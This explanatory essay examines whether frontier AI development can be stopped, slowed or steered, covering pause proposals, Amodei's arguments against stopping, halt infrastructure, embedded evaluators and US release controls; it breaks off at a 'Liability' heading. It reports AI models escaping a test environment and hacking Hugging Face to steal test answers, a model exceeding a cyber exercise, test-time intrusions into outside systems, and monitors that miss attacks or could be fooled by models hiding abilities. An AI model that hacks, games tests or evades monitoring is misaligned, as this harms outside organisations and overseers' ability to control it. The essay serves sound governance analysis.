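# Can AI development be stopped, slowed or only steered?

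## What it would mean to switch off or pause AI development

General-purpose models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build them in successive generations, each more capable than the one before. Proposals to pause or slow this development go back at least to an open letter of 2023. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies asked the US government, in a short public statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The "frontier" is the set of the most capable general-purpose models in existence.

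By that evening 1,134 people had signed. A copy of the day's list on GitHub, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the text as companies, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). By 2 August there were 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). Three quarters of the first day's signatures came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the list is better evidence of opinion inside those two companies than across the industry.

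The signatories argue that if the leading companies automate AI research, which those companies believe they may be close to doing, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then want to buy time. But the signatories expect that no company or country will slow down alone while its competitors continue, and they say that at present "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They want the ability to pause, but their statement does not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

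### Stopping a system and stopping development

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Public debate tends to conflate OpenAI's two responses, one of which dealt with an existing system and the other with the making of new ones. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the two models, an internal research prototype, and cut off its researchers' access to it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also interrupted the training of its own models.

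Shutting down a running AI system is a harder engineering problem than "pull the plug" suggests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that a large model runs across many computers at once, so there is no single plug. OpenAI now uses a second AI system to monitor the reasoning that its agents write out as they work. When the monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This safeguard depends on the monitor detecting the problem. In Anthropic's trials, a comparable monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

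Whether an AI system can be shut down depends on where it is running as well as on whether it is detected. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down a system in known data centres would be fairly straightforward. They do not know whether it is feasible to shut down one that has copied itself onto large numbers of personal computers, and the measures they list for further study include cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

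Even if an emergency shutdown of this kind worked perfectly, the company would still have its chips, staff and methods, and could use them to train a successor. An agreement to stop building stronger models could leave every existing chatbot running.

In November 2025, a member of a Canadian parliamentary committee asked Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), what MIRI meant by "building an off-switch". Bourgon said it meant having "the technical, institutional and legal capability, should there be the political will", to put heavy restrictions on the most powerful general systems (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). This would not shut down all AI development, and self-driving cars, present-day chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery could all stay. MIRI, a Californian non-profit, considers superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the smartest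 humans at every mental task, likely to end in human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. Bourgon added that the world does not yet have the capability to impose such restrictions, or the will to use it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Bourgon's MIRI colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish building an off-switch for AI from using it. The off-switch is the infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They want governments to build it in advance, with the option of stopping some or all activities for a short or long period. A person can therefore favour building an off-switch without favouring its use, which is close to the July signatories' position.

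Another witness at the Canadian hearing, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, doubted that a legislature could sensibly place a moratorium on a technology that nobody can define. This is a strong objection to banning "superintelligence" itself. People who design halts avoid the problem by regulating something measurable, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. Such a rule is workable, but its effectiveness depends on how well computation predicts danger.

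### Halt, pause, pacing and steering

Four words recur in the debate, and people often use them loosely.

A halt is an open-ended stop to building more capable AI, which ends only when stated conditions are met. In October 2025, a group that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, with no end date. Fortune (2025) reported the group's position that the halt should end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Barnett and Scher's version is broader. It covers all dangerous AI development and deployment, and could last decades.

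A pause has a fixed or expected end. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach, for example, though that pause bound only one company. Barnett and Scher also use the word for the opening phase of a halt, some months or years in which governments would prepare something more durable, so a pause may turn into a longer halt.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities while development continues. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The aim is to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and broadest phase of training) by at least six weeks, to January. It did so to guard the model better against theft and to improve its alignment,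 meaning how far it pursues the aims its developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called this a pause. Both terms fit, because pretraining of that one model stopped temporarily while the industry as a whole slowed slightly if at all.

Steering means shaping what companies build, in what order, under what safeguards and for whom, regardless of how fast they build it. In the summer of 2026, US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers, because its capabilities resembled those that had led to the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June. The decision determined who could use GPT-5.6 and when, but did not limit how fast OpenAI could train its next model.

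### What goes into a frontier model

An AI developer needs compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is processing power, which engineers often count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Algorithms are the methods that turn this arithmetic into a working model. Data are the text, code and images it learns from.

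Compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern. It consists of physical objects that fill large buildings, and the advanced chips come from essentially one manufacturer, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre told a committee in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca. Methods are harder to govern because they spread through conversation and publication, and because they can substitute for chips. Suppose governments capped every training run at 10^26 FLOP, and better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. After three years, a run at the cap would produce a model that had once required 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Because a fixed cap would weaken in this way, Barnett and colleagues think a lasting halt may also have to restrict some research on algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

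The supply of skilled labor is also changing. Research published by Anthropic in June 2026 found that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code going into the company's software. A finished model therefore helps build the next one. The process in which AI models build better models that then do the same is called recursive self-improvement.

### Where someone could intervene, and with what powers

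Someone who wanted to slow or stop AI development could act at four stages: the supply of chips, the training of a model, its use inside the company that built it, and its release to customers or the public.

Few developers build frontier models. In late 2026 the main American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a group of Chinese laboratories follows them. Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, any single company that stopped would be overtaken within months, and if the whole American industry stopped, Chinese laboratories would overtake it within about a year.

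The US government has partial power over chips. It restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, but it has no dependable way to locate chips that have left the factory, let alone turn them off. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need to be made more resistant to determined tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part.

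A halt would have the most effect on training, where the powers that already work belong to the companies. Anthropic can delay a model, and OpenAI's safety policy promises to pause development if a system reaches a risk level it calls "critical", though OpenAI itself decides when that promise applies. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face episode may have reached that level; OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote in late July. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what law. Federal speed limits on recursive self-improvement were still only a proposal in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

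Outsiders see less of a model's use inside the company than of any other stage. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. The main innovation for overseeing internal use is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with roughly the access of an employee. By mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to have such independent observers. AFP found no other concrete measure in its survey for Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). As Amodei describes the role, evaluators report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but they cannot order it to stop.

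Governments have the most control over an AI model when it is about to be released. The US government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could hold back or restrict the leading American models, though Nolan describes it as acting "with few rules or transparency". Governments lose this control once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy and alter them. China encourages its laboratories to publish their models' weights.

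The July signatories were right that nobody can pace the whole frontier, since every power on this list that is in use covers one company, one country or one stage. But the technology is further along than their sentence implies. Barnett and colleagues graded 35 possible interventions, from inspections of data centres to protection for whistleblowers, by how ready the technology was in mid-2025. Fifteen faced no technical hurdle, twelve needed significant work, and eight had no working prototype. Most plans for a halt depend on at least one of those eight. However, regular inspection of data centres and a verifiable shutdown of chip factories are among the fifteen. They still need a government willing to order them and rivals willing to accept them.

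### The positions in dispute

People who accept most of this description still draw three different conclusions. Some think AI development has no off-switch and will not get one, so the useful work lies in steering it. Others, including Amodei, want to slow it without stopping it. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks developers must now slow down as well as steer. A third group, including Barnett and Scher, wants a halt by international agreement. Lifland (2026) takes a similar position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposing to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a long slowdown with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

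Five questions divide these camps. The first is whether societies have generally adopted powerful technologies before understanding the risks. The second is whether they have ever managed to delay, restrict or abandon a technology that promised wealth or military advantage. The third is whether competing companies and rival states would slow down together. The fourth is whether an agreement could be checked and enforced, since one that a party can break in secret may be worse than none. The fifth is whether the time gained would outweigh the harm from delay, including later cures and slower growth.

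## The view that AI development cannot be stopped

In April 2025 Dario Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay calling for more work on interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its answers. He wrote that his ten years in the field had taught him that progress in AI is "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that people can still change the order in which things get built, the uses they choose and the details of the rollout.

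His plan for steering AI included some slowing down. He was confident that within five to ten years researchers could reliably diagnose a model's faults from the inside, much as doctors use an MRI scan, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. To give researchers more time, he wanted the US and other democracies to keep advanced chips from China, build a lead of one or two years, and use part of it to work on safety before going further. Without that lead, he thought, rivalry between the two countries would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

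In a footnote, Amodei doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. But he added that a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI emerged, which he did not think had happened yet. The forces he called too powerful to stop therefore depended partly on people's beliefs about the danger, which can change.

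In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He endorsed deliberate slowing later that year, so the essay no longer gives his full position. It is still one of the clearest statements of the case against stopping, and most of that case is in a single paragraph containing five separate claims.

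### The five premises

One argument that AI development cannot be stopped is that the method for building powerful AI is simple. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the regular pattern in which AI systems improve as developers add compute and training tasks. Amodei thinks powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had the transistor. If he is right, nobody can stop AI by keeping the method secret. But the largest training runs also need huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce, and Amodei's own plan for gaining time is to deny those chips to authoritarian states.

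Several companies are close together, so if one of them does not build powerful AI, Amodei writes, "others will do so nearly as fast". This is a good reason to expect little from one company stopping alone, but a much weaker argument against a law that binds all of them, as Amodei accepts. He suggests that democracies could manage the race between their own companies through "a common legal framework" of industry standards and regulation, which is more hopeful than his footnote of the previous April.

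The third premise is that if democracies stop, authoritarian states will continue. It matters more to the argument than the first two because it is Amodei's answer to people who want governments to step in. He says that if every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He is thinking mainly of China, and he fears that democracies that fell behind could end up subjugated. This prediction concerns a stop that democracies make on their own. About a deal that would also bind China, he says only that he cannot see how anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop. He gives two reasons, which are the last two premises.

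The first reason is that the prize is too great. Amodei puts the value of the world's labour at about $60 trillion a year. By his rough calculation, a company that supplied AI labour at 20% of the human price and won 25% of the market would earn 0.20 × 0.25 × $60 trillion, or $3 trillion a year. To illustrate the military value, he asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all, and notes as evidence that US policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation.

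That political evidence was soon out of date, because within six months the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and made OpenAI restrict a third. The military argument also depends on control, since an army of geniuses is worth having only if it obeys its owner. Amodei himself treats misalignment as a real risk, and he thinks a competent security official would describe a country of such geniuses to a head of state as perhaps the gravest threat in a century. A government that believed it could not control the system would have a selfish reason not to build it. The system's value to leaders therefore depends on how likely they think they are to keep control of it, and they may disagree about that or change their minds.

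The other reason is that no one can enforce a stop. Amodei refers to "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", and Bourgon and the July signatories agree that this is lacking. But the signatories concluded that governments should help build the missing tools, whereas Amodei in January took their absence as a reason to give up on stopping. His conclusion depends on the further claim that nobody could build such tools in time, which he does not argue for in the essay.

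### Why a stop might also be undesirable

Amodei has since called stopping or pausing AI development undesirable as well as infeasible. His January essay contains most of the argument that it is undesirable. If humanity handles the risks, he expects a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade", possibly including much longer human lives. Every year of delay would then postpone treatments for people who are ill now, and some of them would die before the treatments arrived.

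Amodei also worries that government action to stop AI development could destroy economic value and would coerce companies that doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. Rules for a fast-moving technology are easy to get wrong. Under its own voluntary safety policy, Anthropic repeatedly drew lines that looked important in advance and silly afterwards. Amodei thinks extreme measures without strong evidence lead mostly to backlash. He still sees "a decent chance" that much more significant action will become necessary, once there is stronger evidence of imminent danger and people understand that danger well enough to write rules against it.

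The fear of subjugation is an objection to democracies stopping alone, and it loses most of its force if China stops too. The lost benefits are an objection to any delay, but they grow roughly in proportion to its length, so they are a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a two-year pause. Anyone who weighs these objections is treating a stop as something governments could choose, because its harms would not matter if it were impossible.

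### The US administration's version

The Trump administration has made a simpler argument, based almost entirely on the race with China. Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that countries would win the future of AI by building, not by fretting about safety. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, predicted that whichever country had the largest AI industry, with all the suppliers and users around it, would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

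Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. He repeated the message at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Amodei and the administration both assume that China would keep going, but Amodei wants a lead over China so that American companies can afford to be careful. In these statements, the administration treated the lead as the goal and safety rules mostly as a hindrance to it. They also disagree about how to get ahead. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, to approved customers in China. Supporters of such sales argue that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Amodei replies that China will develop its own chip industry anyway, and that selling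 it chips in the meantime gives it "a big boost".

Vance's answer to Douthat is weaker than it may sound, because he gave a reason to fear pausing alone but said he did not know whether a pause was possible. Kratsios's position also affects whether the prediction about China comes true. As long as Washington rules out international controls, Beijing has no agreement to sign, and its refusal to stop is little evidence of what it would do if offered a deal.

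### Theories of inevitability

Behind these arguments is an older idea, that technology follows its own course. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The EA Forum's page on the conjecture defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease".

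People who cite Bostrom's conjecture to argue that AI development can't be halted tend to forget that it only covers what happens if research continues. Because it assumes that research continues, it can't show that research must continue. It also gives no dates, so a capability that arrives in 2028 and one that arrives in 2328 would confirm it equally well.

Allan Dafoe proposes a mechanism, which the conjecture lacks. Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he spoke to the podcast 80,000 Hours in February 2025. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than anyone's choices do. From the 1960s to the 1980s, scholars such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. Later historians and sociologists looked closely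 at how particular inventions came about, found people with ideas and interests making decisions, and concluded that determinism was a mistake.

Dafoe thinks both groups were describing something real at different scales. People make choices in the short term, but over centuries competition selects among the results. Critics of determinism have long said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group is free at first to ignore a new technology, but once one group adopts it and gains an advantage in wealth or war, the others have to adopt it too or gradually lose their resources to that group.

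Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says the Tokugawa rulers gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. Historians such as David Howell have shown that this goes too far, since Japanese villagers kept large numbers of guns to drive animals off their crops. The country stayed largely closed for about two centuries. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years, a revolution had brought in a government determined to modernise. Dafoe concludes that Japan had a choice only while the Western powers left it alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea made the choice possible, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom.

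Japan's example supports both sides of the argument about AI. Japan could not hold out forever against rivals with better weapons, which supports Amodei's worry about stopping alone. But it did hold out for two hundred years without agreement from anyone else. American AI companies, whose competitors are a few months behind, are in a situation much more like Wiblin's steppe than Japan's. However, Dafoe's mechanism starts only when some group adopts the technology and gains from it. An agreement kept by every capable state would prevent that first adoption, though each state would still be tempted to break it.

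Dafoe also observes that researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks, the kind of program underlying today's models, long before those ideas had much effect, because computation was too expensive. Once it became cheap enough, any doctoral student could experiment, and someone was bound to find the breakthroughs. He infers that each invention has a window of time and seldom comes much earlier or later. If he is right, the price and supply of computation largely determine when breakthroughs come. Anyone who could restrict the supply could therefore delay them, even though the argument seems to support inevitability.

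Some critics argue that describing advanced AI as inevitable denies citizens the chance to imagine it differently or refuse it. Dafoe replies that a naive view of what is possible harms reformers, because they will spend their effort where the system most resists change. I think both can be right, but Dafoe's reply applies only where that resistance is real, which needs evidence in each case.

### Delay, and who could impose it

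Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive eventually, people may be able to delay it by a long time. For example, a fixed cap on the computation used to train a model could delay progress, even though the cap weakens every year as methods improve. As an illustration, if the largest training run grew fourfold each year and better methods made each unit of computation three times as effective each year, the combined gain would be twelvefold a year, or about 250,000-fold in five years. If a cap held the largest run at its starting size and methods improved at the same rate, developers would need a little over eleven years to make the same gain (3^11.3 ≈ 250,000), a delay of about six years. In practice, secret training runs could shorten the delay, and a shortage of chips for experiments could lengthen it.

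Amodei describes what export controls could achieve as "a slight moderation" in AI development. He thinks they could hold authoritarian countries back by a few years at most, because by then those countries will be making their own chips. But he also thinks powerful AI may be only one or two years away. If so, a buffer of two or three years could double the time left to prepare, which is more than a slight change. His argument is much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a delay of that size.

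The word "cannot" also means different things depending on who is trying to stop.

| Who stops | Why it would fail, on Amodei's account | What someone would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its competitors build the same thing nearly as fast | How far apart the companies are |
| Every company in the democracies | Authoritarian states keep going | How large the lead is, and how long chip controls would preserve it |
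| Every state able to build frontier models | Nobody could persuade them all or enforce the deal | Whether restraint would serve their interests, and whether inspectors could catch cheating |

People often infer the claim in the bottom row from the one in the top row. A company that stopped would lose its place, but governments have powers that companies lack, including the power to bind all companies at once. Similarly, several governments might be able to stop together even though one that stopped alone would lose its lead.

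The conclusion that nobody can stop AI therefore depends on two premises in the bottom row, that rival states would refuse a joint stop and that no one could enforce one if they agreed. The simple recipe, the crowded field of companies and the trillions of dollars all make a stop harder, but they would not make a deal fail if the major powers wanted it and could check compliance. Both premises are factual claims about how governments behave and what inspectors can detect. They may well be true, but neither follows from the nature of technology, and the record of earlier technologies is evidence about both.

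Competition of the kind Dafoe describes would also limit steering. He thinks it is hard to see two workable paths before the market does, and hard to predict where each leads. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which became one of the main ways of making chatbots useful. Dafoe suggests that without their work, commercial developers might have produced it perhaps two years later, because customers do not want a product that ignores them. He still considers safety research a very good bet, but advises putting the extra effort into problems that the market would not solve in time, such as an AI system that hides its real aims from the people testing it.

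## Steering: rules on what is built, how it is tested and who may release it

Most of the rules now proposed for steering AI come from older industries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. He wants an agency modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory tests and the power to block or recall unsafe models.

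Until then Amodei had asked governments mainly for transparency. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. An AI safety law written in 2023 might well have created useless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, hoping the disclosures would help lawmakers write better rules later. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for those rules. His main evidence is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

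### Risk assessments by the company

A developer can assess the risk before it trains a model, or before it lets its own staff use one. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a long example. It is a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated step, written for someone else to judge. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not hiding any strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that if a model were misaligned after all, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it rates this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were severe and affected all of the model's behaviour.

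A layered safety argument can make a risk look very small. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has dangerous hidden abilities, a 1 in 20 chance that it is misaligned, and a 1 in 5 chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. But they may not be independent, because a model that can tell when it is being tested could hide its abilities, behave well and pass the checks on the monitoring too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. Sudden change is a particular problem for an assessment made before training, when assessors can only extrapolate from smaller models.

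If the result is bad, the company applies its own policy, which it can rewrite. In the same report, Anthropic announced new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but state officials cannot reject an assessment or forbid the use.

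A company can also see a danger and carry on, which better assessments would not fix. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Compulsory testing by outsiders

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative outline published alongside Amodei's essay, would require an independent evaluator to review the developer's tests and risk reports, while the essay asks for a qualified third party to do the testing. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that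 earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

Companies that choose their own testers might choose lenient ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's plan would bar evaluators with financial ties to the developer and set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that assignment helps. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally pick and pay the private auditors who check their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluators have a harder job, because nobody can check their findings by measuring a model's misalignment with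 a second instrument.

Outside testing has already found a model going beyond a test exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in this way in 9 of 43 runs. The institute published its findings in August. The episode also exposed a fault in the testing, and the institute has since stopped leaving internet access on as standard.

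Having to hand over records can help a developer find incidents it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth case in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

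Anna August, who audits AI systems, found that a university chatbot meant for general questions about the academic calendar had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but recorded nothing, because no rule required them to. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) argues that such discoveries should not depend on goodwill. It calls on governments to require registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports on a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits that cover test environments as well as finished products. None of these rules would slow developers down much, which makes them easier to pass but also limits what they can achieve.

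The European Union has gone furthest in making duties like these compulsory, but many have yet to take effect. Its AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Even then, August points out, the requirements would not cover her university's chatbot, and a near miss that harmed nobody would not count as a serious incident.

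### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Embedded evaluators can examine how a company trains a model as well as how the finished model behaves. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, citing the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. By November he reported that the work had begun. He expects such practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices won them over, and rivals then take an interest. OpenAI's matching pledge, made within hours of his, fits that account. Recruits' preferences seem less likely to spread a practice that would make a company lose its lead.

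Critics think the banking comparison leaves out enforcement power. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. US regulators can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its executives. A METR evaluator who finds something alarming at Anthropic can only document it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them, ties close enough that an accountant might have to decline an audit.

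But supervisors don't always use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. AI evaluators currently have access, but they lack the other two things an embedded evaluator needs, which are an authority willing to act on its findings and a rule about how soon that authority must act.

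On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

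- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the others

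Large companies already organise financial auditing this way. The Accord has no legal force and no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The text leaves room for later laws. Until such laws pass, the outside auditor reports to a company's board, whose members have a legal duty to its shareholders.

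### The power to block a release

In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted the leading American models without a new law. In early June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The description is fair, because a company that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its best models will not treat submitting its own as optional.

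Outsiders don't know what the government examines or what would make a model fail. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner lists open questions about which models it covers, who may read it, and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question could affect testing by bodies such as the UK's institute. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, has sued to see the framework.

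Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order laid the groundwork for workable oversight but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. These early criticisms are compatible, because under this system a developer could release a dangerous model without submitting it, and officials could block a safe one for political reasons. Amodei's version would allow models to be blocked only for his four dangers and would add safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic would also tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeat offences.

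Anthropic stands to gain from some of these rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds weaken that charge because they would exempt start-ups. But Anthropic would still have an advantage over a rival that was just becoming large enough to be covered and had no compliance staff.

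US courts may also limit such a power. Whether a model's weights count as speech is unsettled, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate models whose developers publish the weights. The practical difficulty is worse than the legal one. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so any block has to come before publication.

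In Europe, the power to block a model has a published legal basis in the AI Act. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and require it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But these powers, like the American power and Amodei's proposal, apply to supplying a model to customers. To stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one, a government would need the power to forbid a training run or an internal use. A decision to license training would also have to be based on forecasts, because the model would not exist yet.

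### Liability for harm

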